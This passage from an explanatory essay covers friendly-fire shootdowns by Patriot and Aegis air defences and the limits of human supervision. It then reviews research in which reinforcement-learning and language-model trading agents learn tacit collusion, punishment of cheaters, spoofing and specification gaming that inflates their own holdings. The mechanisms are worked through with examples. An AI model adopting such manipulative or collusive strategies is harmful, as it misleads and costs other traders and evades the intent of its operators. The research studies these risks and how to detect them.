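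If every unit had seen every flight, the units would have had nearly 2.5 million opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and two shootdowns would be a rate of less than one per million. No radar covers the whole theatre, so the real number of sightings was smaller, but the board still put it in the millions.

The share of engagements that are mistakes depends heavily on how many real missiles there are:

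mistaken share = friendly aircraft engaged / (friendly aircraft engaged + enemy missiles engaged)

With nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, the friendly share is 2/11, or 18 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2 per cent, and the same software would have looked extremely accurate. Safeguard's designers expected a sky full of enemy warheads, whereas in 2003 friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

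This also affects how much a crew should believe a warning. Suppose the odds are 1 to 4,000 that an object is an enemy missile, that missiles never answer an IFF challenge, and that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer. A missing reply makes the odds 20 times higher, or 1 to 200. Suppose also that missiles always match the missile profile and one friendly aircraft in 100 happens to match it. If the object matches too, the odds rise to 1 to 2, which is still only a one-in-three chance that it is a missile.

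The figures of one in 20 and one in 100 are invented, and the two signs may not be independent. The figures would imply that about 20 friendly flights looked like missiles during the invasion. That may be roughly right, because Bode and Watts quote a reporter with the Patriot batteries who said the system labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. None of the 11 engagements involved a real anti-radiation missile, so the true odds that the Tornado was one were probably even lower.

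A crew might reasonably fire even if there is only a one-in-three chance that the object is a missile. If it is a missile and they wait, they may be dead within a minute. If they fire by mistake, the victims are people in an aircraft whom they can't see. The people who set the criteria and flight routes before the battle would therefore have to improve the odds, as the Defense Science Board recognised when it recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft.

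Scharre is also concerned that automated weapons running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human crews make mistakes in different ways. A profile that matches a descending Tornado at one Patriot battery will match it at every other battery with the same settings. In semi-automatic mode the crews provide some variety, but much less if the Army has trained all of them to trust the machine.

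### Aegis and the decision to fire

The US Navy has a comparable system called Aegis, which can also fire without human action. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's training and guidance favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy preferred its sailors to identify contacts and decide when to fire. Several qualified people take part in a typical Aegis engagement. This arrangement prevents some of Patriot's failures, but it has failed in other ways.

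In the worst case, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had about four minutes to decide. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as the opposite of over-trust, because the crew ignored what Aegis displayed.

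The Aegis system also contributed to the error. Bode and Watts explain that it automatically changed the airliner's track number, then reassigned the old number to a Navy jet landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that really was descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data but judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held fire. Scharre values this variation in human judgement, although it did not prevent the airliner from being shot down.

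The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024. They were protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for incoming anti-ship missiles, and the captain ordered missiles fired at them. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile narrowly missed its target.

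The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the ship's IFF and the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions were degraded, and that the Aegis software had faults. It also found that the crew had trained too little with the carrier and its aircraft to recognise them reliably in a confused situation. But investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to the ship.

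Human judgement therefore accounted for more of the error here than in the Tornado case. The carrier's jets were returning from a mission, as friendly aircraft around a carrier do every day, and the *Gettysburg* was not cut off from the ships around it the way the Patriot battery was. The computer supplied poor data to people who then made a bad decision, but it did not choose the targets and fire on its own.

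In both cases, a missing or unreliable IFF reply counted against a friendly aircraft. This is partly deliberate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that IFF equipment might not be working and told crews to have aircraft look at the contact. If there was no time for that, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule is as simple as any in Patriot's software, and people can apply it just as mechanically.

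### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, apparently because of friendly fire. Patriot batteries were defending the area, and some early commentators suspected automation. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, and asked whether all three jets could have failed to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge.

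Later news reports attributed the losses to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If they are right, the incident is not evidence about automated air defence, and the main questions are what the pilot saw and what controllers on the ground had said. Press reports are weaker evidence than a published investigation, but stronger than a guess based on which weapons were nearby.

The early suspicion of Patriot was understandable, because a Patriot battery had shot down the Tornado over Kuwait 23 years earlier. New Lines Magazine doubted it because Patriot was there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and an F-15 looks very different from one on a sensor. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 did not require anyone to mistake the jet's flight for a missile's. The system reported a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor homed in on the jet.

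The cause of an incident is hard to infer from its outline. The loss of three jets at once could equally result from a machine repeating an error quickly or from one pilot making the same mistake three times. Investigators need the launch records, the operating mode and the IFF data to tell these apart. The British inquiry into the Tornado had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, but still could not determine for certain why the IFF had failed.

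### Thinner supervision and real attacks

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, from ships' guns to defences against ballistic missiles, that at least 60 countries have operated. They argue that the friendly-fire cases belong to a much longer trend. Over several decades, upgrades have gradually given machines more of the work of finding, ranking and engaging targets, and the operator's job has shifted from active control to passive supervision.

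Bode and Watts use response time as one sign of how much control people still have. Five short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds to detect and engage a target in automatic mode. In that time, an operator would have to notice the target, understand what the machine was about to do and stop it. Bode and Watts think people have real control only if they understand the system, understand the situation and can question the machine's choice, but six seconds leaves little time to question it.

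Their evidence is better on what these systems can do than on how crews use them. Much of it comes from manufacturers and the press, and the rules for when crews should use automatic mode are often secret. A six-second response time does not necessarily limit human control to six seconds, since a person usually chose when to switch on automatic mode and which direction to defend. For a while after 2003, Patriot operations shifted towards more human control, with Weapon Safe and tighter restrictions on who could authorise a launch.

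After those changes, Hawley's team still saw mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. They also found that the training was not producing crews who could handle the system, so the Army had asked people to supervise more closely without giving them enough practice.

A strong reply to Bode and Watts is that people need this automation because some attacks are too fast for them. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board noted that the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, so this was not the hardest possible test. Patriot batteries have since shot down Russian ballistic missiles over Ukraine.

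Hawley, one of Patriot's best-informed critics, accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large missile attack. Bode and Watts report that the Russian S-400 can engage up to 36 targets at once. If 36 missiles arrived within a minute and a crew needed ten seconds to check each, the crew could check only six in that time. Crews who trusted the machine too little would let missiles through, which might kill far more people than the three who died in 2003.

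After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley believed this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

One compromise is to use automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond, and to require approval for everything else. This protects friendly aircraft only if the software classifies targets correctly. Patriot was already set up in roughly this way on 2 April 2003. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the false track was a ballistic one. Some developers hope that machine learning will improve classification.

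## Trading algorithms that learn to collude and manipulate

People wrote the rules that failed at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, so learned trading policies are a better test of whether a small, fast component can acquire an aim nobody gave it. Researchers have put small learning programs into simulated markets and rewarded them only for profit. Some programs stopped competing with each other and some placed orders that misled other traders, although nobody had programmed either strategy.

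Tacit collusion is economists' term for competitors keeping prices high, or otherwise holding back from competing, without an agreement or any communication. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it may not cover programs that learn to collude this way on their own.

### A table that learns to keep prices high

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profits counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in the current row, but occasionally picks one at random to find out what the others are worth.

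After each round, the program updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + ρ × highest value in the new row)

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single result can move the estimate. The discount factor, ρ, sets how much the next round counts compared with this one.

Suppose two sellers, A and B, each charge a high or a low price every round. If both charge high, each earns 10. If both charge low, each earns 4. If only one charges low, it takes most of the customers and earns 13, while the other earns 1. In a single round, charging low is better whatever the other seller does, so competition should leave each with 4.

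Now give each seller a memory of the last round. Suppose B has already learned to charge high if the two prices matched last time and low if they differed. A's table looks like this:

| Last round | Value of charging high | Value of charging low |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 100 | 105 |
| Prices differed | 80 | 90 |
| Both low | 100 | 95 |

Let α be 0.5 and ρ be 0.9. Both sellers charged the high price last time, so seller A uses the top row. It undercuts because the entry for undercutting, 105, is higher than the entry for charging the high price, 100.

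1. A earns 13, and the next state is "prices differed", where the highest value is 90. The entry for undercutting becomes 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (13 + 0.9 × 90) = 99.5, which is now below the 100 for charging high.
2. A charges low again, because 90 is more than 80. B also charges low this time, so A earns only 4. The next state is "both low", with a highest value of 100, and the entry becomes 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (4 + 0.9 × 100) = 92.
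3. A charges high, and so does B. A earns 10 and the entry stays at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 100) = 100.

The sellers are back at high prices, and A no longer undercuts B. If A later tries a low price at random, the value of that price in its table drops further, to about 97.7. The table records only that a price cut leads to a row with smaller numbers. It contains no description of B or of a deal.

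The example assumes that B had already learned a rule for responding to price cuts, which is the hardest part. Experiments are needed to find out whether two programs that both start from nothing will learn such rules.

### A simulated market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs into a standard economic model of a financial market. In each period a new asset trades once, like an option on its last day. Two speculators know its payout, v. Each chooses a quantity x to buy or sell and earns (v − p) × x, where p is the price.

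A large order moves the price towards the payout, which leaves less profit per unit for both speculators. Trading aggressively is therefore like cutting prices, since it wins a bigger share of a smaller total profit. Speculators in a cartel would place smaller orders to keep the total profit higher.

The market also includes noise traders, who send random orders, and "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, regardless of the news. A market maker sets the price and tries to avoid both pricing errors and a large holding.

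Each program is about as small and narrow in scope as a learned policy can be. Its only inputs are the last price, the last payout and the current payout, and its only output is an order size. Dou and colleagues divided the inputs into 31, 10 and 10 levels and allowed 15 order sizes, so each program's table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. The table fits easily in a processor's fast memory, and a decision means finding the largest of 15 numbers, so a trained program could act within microseconds.

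To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues compared the programs' profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, continuing each until neither program's strategy had changed for a million consecutive periods. The average score was well above 0 at every noise level they tried, but the programs reached those scores in two different ways.

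### Collusion through punishment

When there is little noise and there are many information-insensitive investors, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy, in which both trade cautiously as long as the last price looks normal. If it moved too far, they trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. In one such market, Δ was about 0.75 and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

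The programs can't see each other's orders, so the price is their only evidence of what the other did. To test for punishment, Dou and colleagues waited until training was over, then added an unexpected random order that moved the price as though a speculator had traded too hard. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after that, as one would expect if punishment is triggered once the price moves far enough.

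The learning process explains how this can happen without any planning. Early on, when both programs act mostly at random, aggressive trading earns the most. As random choices become rarer, both programs trade aggressively against each other, and profits fall along with the values in the table. Occasional experiments then show that holding back earns more after a moderate price move. When both programs hold back, the price moves moderately, so they return to the same rows of the table and hold back again. The punishment occurs because aggressive trading still has the highest value after a large price move.

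Price-trigger collusion depends on the price being informative. Dou and colleagues prove that such collusion is impossible, even for perfectly rational traders, when there is a lot of noise or there are few information-insensitive investors. Noise means that a large price move reveals little about what the other speculator did. When information-insensitive investors are few, the market maker concentrates on setting an accurate price, and the speculators have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they know.

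### Collusion through a shared mistake

The programs still earned more than the competitive profit in those conditions because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a cautious order always earns 5, while an aggressive one earns either 26 or −14 with equal chances, for an average of 6. Suppose also that future rounds don't count, α stays at 0.5, and the program's estimate for the aggressive order starts at the correct value of 6.

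One unlucky result takes the aggressive order's value to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−14) = −4. The program then chooses the cautious order and, unless it experiments, never corrects the −4. One lucky result would have taken the value to 16, but the program would then have kept choosing the aggressive order, and the next unlucky result would have brought the value down to 1. Underestimates therefore tend to outlast overestimates, which later results correct. Noise affects aggressive orders most, so they are the ones the program stops choosing.

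A single program with this bias would lose some profit to its rivals, but when all the speculators have it, they all hold back and together earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". They acknowledge that it may not count as collusion under a stricter definition, because it doesn't depend on a threat. With or without a threat, the effects on everyone else are much the same, because the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information.

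| | Punishment | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | A lot of noise, or few such investors |
| More noise | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| More weight on future profit | Strengthens it | Little effect |
| More speculators | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

The last row comes from an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues.

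Learning was slow, with sessions taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted a millisecond, that would be roughly six hours to 19 months of continuous trading. But each period has to include a payout, and with options that expire daily, even 20 million periods would take over 50,000 years. A firm could realistically train such a program only in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. The collusion would then have to continue when the program traded against a rival trained elsewhere.

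### What memory adds

Selling a large holding is another narrow task in which trading programs affect one another. Suppose two agents must each sell 100 units within ten steps, and every sale pushes the price down for both. If each sells ten units a step, each loses 13 to the falling price on a holding worth 1,000. But each agent can lose less by selling before the other has pushed the price down. If each picks its best schedule given the other's, both sell about 22 units in the first step and three in the last, and each loses about 14. If both avoid this rush, they are doing the equivalent of keeping prices high.

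In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) varied how much such agents could see. Agents that saw the current price stayed close to the competitive result, even when the network was changed to make the price more prominent. Agents that could also use recent prices and their own past trades beat the competitive result far more often and for longer, though they never reached the fully cooperative result.

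Some agents in the same study had to fix their whole schedule before the first trade, so they couldn't react to anything. In some market setups, even these agents beat a competitive benchmark. So good results for the sellers aren't enough to show that one agent is deterring another.

In a follow-up experiment in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) looked directly for deterrence. They trained ten pairs of agents with memory, and both agents in every pair had lower costs than under competition. To find a tempting way to cheat, they trained a new agent against an opponent that always followed the learned schedule. They then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of that cheating strategy and let it act freely afterward.

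The other agent couldn't respond until the second step, when it could see from the price that something had changed. It then sold faster than usual from the second step to the fifth, while the cheating agent still had most of its units to sell. In all 10,000 tests, the cheating agent lost more from this response than it gained by cheating. During the original training, the same kind of cheating became more common until about the 18,000th of 40,000 practice sales and then declined, which fits the idea that punishment had made it unprofitable.

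The response barely changed the punishing agent's own costs. Koulouris and Campajola found nearby schedules that would have cost it less and hurt the cheating agent less. They interpret this as real punishment, but it could also mean that the punishing agent had not quite learned the best reply. Either way, the cheating agent loses, which would discourage a learner in its position from trying again.

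These agents were larger than a Q-table but still tiny. A network of their design has roughly 140,000 weights, while by the earlier calculation a network of up to 10 million could run within 10 microseconds. The market was less realistic than the agents, with only two sellers and almost no random price movement, so each seller could infer the other's actions almost exactly from the price. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary market noise would weaken punishment considerably. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only one kind of cheating.

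### Learned spoofing

Navinder Sarao designed the program that spoofed other traders on the day of the flash crash. A learning algorithm could arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error. If it happens to post a large sell order, other traders may lower their prices, which makes its next purchase cheaper. The algorithm then assigns a higher value to posting such orders and does it more often, without needing a concept of deception.

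Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, first trained a recogniser for spoofing in a simulated market, using an agent with a hand-written spoofing strategy as the example. Byrd then replaced that agent with a learner rewarded only for profit, which discovered spoofing by itself. When Byrd used the recogniser to change the learner's reward, the learner avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it would have made by spoofing. The method should work for other bad behaviour, but only if somebody has anticipated the behaviour and can supply a recogniser for it.

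In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) mathematically derived the conditions under which a learning algorithm will spoof a limit order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. A regulator or firm could check these conditions against market data. In their model, the more risk a market maker is willing to bear on the stock it holds, the more often the learned strategy includes spoofing.

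*Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) applied a simple version of these conditions to Nasdaq data and found that an algorithm could learn to spoof in that market. This is closer to real trading than a simulation with invented parameters, but it shows only that the incentive exists, and no actual program had been caught learning to spoof.

### Prices that rise because the traders own the asset

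A program can also distort a market without misleading or punishing anyone. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies a market maker and a trader that both adjust their behaviour in small steps to increase the value of their holdings, measured at the latest price.

Suppose the trader and the market maker each own 100 shares at a price of 10. The trader buys one share from the market maker, which pushes the price up to 10.10. The trader now has 101 shares worth 1,020.10 and has paid 10.10, so it is 10 better off. The market maker has 99 shares worth 999.90 and has received 10.10, so it is also 10 better off. Neither has gained anything it could spend, because the market contains no more cash or shares than before.

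Foscari and colleagues prove that learners with this reward will, without communicating, reach a region where the price keeps drifting further above the level that news alone would justify. The result holds whether they optimize for the next step or the distant future. The proof treats each side of the market as a single agent and rules out short selling (betting that the price will fall). Real markets have short sellers who would profit by pushing an inflated price back down, so the drift would probably not continue indefinitely.

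This is a clear case of specification gaming, much like the hypothetical policy that pushed up the closing price.

### Learners that keep competing

Not every experiment produces collusion. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, trained market makers that earn money from the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. They first trained one agent on its own, then trained three kinds of rival against it: one to maximise its own profit, one to minimise the first agent's profit, and one that could shift between these goals.

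The rivals competed with the first agent, and the one trained to hurt it took much of its business and narrowed the average spread, which is good for customers. Even the purely self-interested rival learned to charge less. When it ran alone in the same market, its average spread was 4.19, compared with 4.96 for the agent that had trained without a competitor.

However, the design left little room for collusion. The first agent's policy was fixed while the rivals trained, so they couldn't teach it to cooperate or learn from its retaliation. The agents also couldn't see each other's actions and had no record of past prices. Koulouris and Campajola's agents mostly failed to collude without memory too. Firms that want to avoid learned collusion might start by limiting what their programs remember, although that could make the programs worse at trading.

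A stronger challenge is that programs may stop colluding when they meet unfamiliar rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) notes that in a well-known pricing experiment, two Q-learners needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude. When researchers later paired programs that had trained separately, the collusion faded at first and returned after roughly 40,000 rounds. If the separately trained programs had stopped learning, a pair could even earn less than they would have by competing.

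Luo and colleagues let sellers choose which trained program to use and how fast it should keep learning. For Q-learners, collusion weakened when the sellers interacted for fewer rounds, when the programs started with pessimistic values, and when one seller had higher costs. Unequal costs are normal in business, so collusion is probably less of a danger than experiments with identical sellers suggest. Still, when costs were equal, every type of algorithm they tested had at least one stable combination of choices that led to high prices.

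Similar software could weaken this protection. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings, which they think helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. If several firms build on the same model or buy from the same supplier, their programs may be more alike than the firms realise.

### Poor exploration or real collusion

Some apparent collusion may just be a failure to learn. A program that stops experimenting too early can settle on high prices because it never properly tested low ones. Koulouris and Campajola cite work on this effect by the economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and checked their own agents for it. The agents kept experimenting throughout training and, at every step where they had a choice, tried trades on both sides of the competitive level. They repeatedly came close to competitive costs, so they had evidently tried competing before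 moving away from it.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) offers a more general test. The test copies a running market, including all the random events still to come, and forces one agent in the copy to cheat. If its rival behaves differently in the copy than in the original, it must be responding to the cheating. If the rival doesn't respond and cheating is profitable, nobody is enforcing the high profits.

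In a pricing game, Q-learners behaved like genuine colluders. When one cut its price, its rival responded with a cut about 1.3 times as large, and the cheating lost money. In a trading market, Q-learners had moved 86 per cent of the way from competition to a cartel, but when one cheated, its rival didn't react, and the cheater gained 23 per cent of a normal period's profit. Programs that gave no weight to future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, competed even less. When Tran and Yu let the learners update the values of actions they had not taken, the collusion-like effect disappeared.

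The argument about poor exploration therefore holds in some cases but not others. It doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, because Tran and Yu's trading market has no information-insensitive investors, and Dou and colleagues expect only the shared mistake in such a market. Better learning methods would correct that mistake, but they might make punishment more effective.

### What language-model traders learn

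Tran and Yu also trained language models to set prices and trade. Language models are too slow for the fastest trading, but a firm could use them for slower decisions. Most experiments used a model with 600 million weights. What the model learned depended on its opponent.

- **Against copies of itself**, it learned a fixed mark-up over cost and ignored the other seller. Its prices ended up close to the competitive level.
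- **Against a rival that copied its last price**, it learned to keep prices high, but not to punish. When two copies of the resulting model met, they earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, and either could have gained by undercutting.
- **Against a rival that often undercut it**, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this model earned almost exactly the same high profit, but a 10 per cent cut now lost money, because the other copy followed it. This worked in four out of nine training runs.

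Nobody looking only at prices and profits could have told the last two pairs apart. The enforcement was also accidental, since the model had learned to match price cuts to exploit a cheat. This behavior enforced a cartel only when the model was paired with a copy of itself, as might happen if two competing firms deployed the same model.

None of the language models discovered the full price war that would have stopped the cheating rival, even though it would have been profitable. In each run, the models tried it only five to 23 times in about 40,000 chances. Q-learners, which try everything, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience. A Q-learner is a simple table, but it can discover a harsher strategy than a language model because it starts with no habits.

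A trading rule that ignores rivals can also produce a cartel-like result. One language model learned to order exactly as many units as the value stated in its prompt. This looked almost perfectly competitive in one market but earned as much as a cartel in a deeper market, where large orders move the price less.

Models that had no special training rarely punished anyone. Among those setting prices, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in their notes but never carried them out. A firm that searched its trading agents' notes for such language would get false alarms from harmless models, and it couldn't check a Q-table this way because a Q-table produces no notes. Tran and Yu warn that their training runs were short and their models small, so larger models may learn strategies that these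 did not.

### Evidence from real markets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Investigators have not publicly shown that learning programs taught themselves to collude or spoof in a financial market. According to an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. His remark is weaker evidence than a documented case, and cooperation between trading programs could have many causes.

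The field evidence is better for ordinary goods. Luo and colleagues cite several studies that document collusive behaviour in online retail and other markets where software changes prices. In the best-known example, profit margins at German petrol stations rose where two neighbouring rivals had both apparently adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. The researchers had to infer from the prices which stations used the software, and could not see whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

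People have colluded in financial markets without machines. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq almost never quoted certain prices for many heavily traded shares, which kept spreads wide. The pattern raised suspicion, but no one could tell from prices alone how the other dealers would have responded to one who quoted the avoided prices. Investigators of trading programs have the same problem. Tran and Yu's test would answer that question, but it requires a copy of the program and a realistic copy of the market, which a regulator would probably have to demand from the firm.

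The lack of cases is therefore only moderate evidence that learned collusion is rare. The simulations give better reasons to expect it to be limited. Real markets are noisy, have many participants and change quickly, and all three make collusion through punishment harder to sustain. Collusion through the shared mistake is more worrying in this respect, because noise strengthens it.

### Whose intentions count

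These experiments show that a simple, bounded component, even a table of 46,500 numbers, can learn a strategy that nobody intended. Whether this counts as misalignment is less clear, because that depends on what the designers or operators wanted. A firm that trains a program to make money might not object if the program makes more by colluding.

| What the program learned | Does the owner gain? | Is it misaligned with the owner? |
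|---|---|---|
| Holding back, with punishment for cheating | Yes | Only if the owner would object |
| Holding back through a shared mistake | Yes, but it could earn more by trading harder | No, it has failed to learn its task |
| Spoofing | Yes, unless it is caught | Yes, if the owner wanted only lawful profit |
| Pushing up the price of its own holdings | Only on paper | Yes |

One test of whether a trading program is aligned with its owner is whether the owner would keep running it after hearing its strategy explained. Most firms would presumably stop a program that spoofed, since Sarao's conduct led to a criminal conviction. In that case, the goal "make money" left out something the firm wanted, and the program exploited the omission. Some firms might be happy to keep a program that held back from competing, and that program would be aligned with its owner while harming everyone who trades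 with it.

It seems clearer to use "misalignment" for a conflict between a system and the people who design or run it, and to call a conflict with what society wants misuse or harm to the market. Defining misalignment by what society wants, as expressed in its laws, would cover the satisfied owner, but it would also make Sarao's program misaligned, although it did exactly what he built it to do. A regulator needs to deal with both problems, while a firm's own testing can be expected to find only misalignment.

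Learned strategies are hard to handle legally because liability often depends on intent. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no secret agreement without an agreement, and no wrongdoing without intent. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", but other traders lose the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour for this reason, and they note that existing antitrust enforcement, which looks for communication or shared intent, leaves the behaviour largely unaddressed.

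It is also unclear whether these programs are "reliably pursuing" anything. A finished Q-table can't look for another strategy if someone blocks the one it has learned, but training can find one. When Dou and colleagues changed the market so that punishment no longer worked and trained new programs, those programs still earned profits above the competitive level, through the shared mistake. Any steering happens in the slow loop, over millions of simulated periods, and the fast loop only looks up the result. The slow loop is also where a firm has time to run a test like Tran and Yu's. If the firm finds that its program spoofs and deploys it anyway, the firm has the intent that the program lacked.

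## What trading firms run at each speed

The simulated programs that learned to collude or spoof matter much less if real firms still trade by hand-written rules. Real firms have partly moved from such rules to machine learning. Regulators and the firms themselves describe its use in predicting prices, scheduling large orders and, above all, research. The last step before an order reaches the exchange still seems to follow fixed rules. How much a learned model decides between those uses and the last step is mostly secret.

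| Layer | Time available | What it does | Documented methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order handling and risk checks | Microseconds or less | Sends, cancels or blocks orders | Fixed rules, often in hardware |
| Price prediction | Microseconds to milliseconds | Estimates where the price will go next | Decision trees; small neural networks in research papers |
| Execution schedule | Seconds to hours | Splits a large order and times the pieces | Fixed schedules; machine learning, including reinforcement learning |
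| Research and strategy design | Hours to weeks | Trains the models and chooses their settings | Large neural networks and language models |

### Order handling and risk checks

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes measurements from the London Stock Exchange in which traders frequently raced each other for the same opportunity. The races lasted microseconds. To compete at that speed, firms use specialised chips, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits they can reconfigure after purchase.

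Risk checks suit these chips because most are simple comparisons, such as whether an order's value exceeds a cap. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, tells firms to have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override, and to write the limits into the code where possible. A learned model would add nothing here, because a rule such as "reject anything over $1 million" already does exactly what the firm wants.

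### Price prediction

A price predictor uses the list of waiting orders to estimate whether the price is about to rise or fall. The best official evidence of live use is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which reports that firms in heavily traded markets already use decision trees, a method based on a series of yes-or-no questions, to improve the predictions behind their strategies. The wording does not make clear whether the trees run during trading or only help to set the numbers beforehand. The Bank added that autonomous AI trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production".

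Hedges (2026), in *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction*, measured what a larger predictor gains, using ten days of order data for five Finnish shares. More computation generally gave better forecasts, roughly according to a power law:

error = A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation and A is a constant. The exponent α averaged between 0.027 and 0.094, depending on how far ahead the model was predicting. At those values, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 6 to 19 per cent. However, the largest networks used more computation than the middle-sized ones and forecast no better.

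More computation does not always mean more delay. On Hedges' laptop, a typical model of one tree-based type performed 528 operations in 4.34 milliseconds, while another type performed 12,276 in 0.28 milliseconds. A neural network performed about 21 million in 1.2 milliseconds. The speed ranking depended on how well each model's software suited the machine, so a firm with a tight latency limit doesn't necessarily have to choose the simplest model.

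A trading firm has to weigh accuracy against the chance of arriving too late. Suppose a correct trade earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1. A small model is right 55 per cent of the time and reaches 80 per cent of trades before its rivals. A larger model is right 60 per cent of the time but reaches only 20 per cent of trades first.

- Small model: 0.8 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 8 cents per opportunity
- Large model: 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 4 cents per opportunity

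If the forecast is about the next ten minutes and no other firm is racing to trade first, the smaller model earns 10 cents and the larger one earns 20, so the firm should use the larger one.

Slowing a market down could bring more complex models into it. Aldridge discusses frequent batch auctions, which treat all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous. Since arriving first within the interval would bring no advantage, a firm could use the interval to run a larger neural network.

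Researchers are also trying to fit larger models into the existing time limits. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026) puts the predictor inside the switches that carry network traffic, so the data doesn't have to reach a server first. *FINN-GL* (2025) adapts neural networks with memory to run on FPGAs. Neither paper is evidence that firms use these methods in live trading. *FINN-GL* also notes that most papers on predicting prices from order books don't report how long their models take to run, so the models' accuracy is little help in judging whether a firm could use them in a fast loop.

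### Execution schedules

Brokers split large orders into smaller ones, called child orders, to limit the effect on the price. Spreading the child orders over minutes or hours leaves time to run a much larger model before each decision.

ESMA has seen managing the market impact of large orders as the most promising use of AI in trading, according to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. Global Trading reported that some brokers and large funds had built machine-learning models to split orders across venues and times. Most algorithms at banks and large market makers still followed fairly transparent rules, though many big firms that trade with their own money were adding machine learning.

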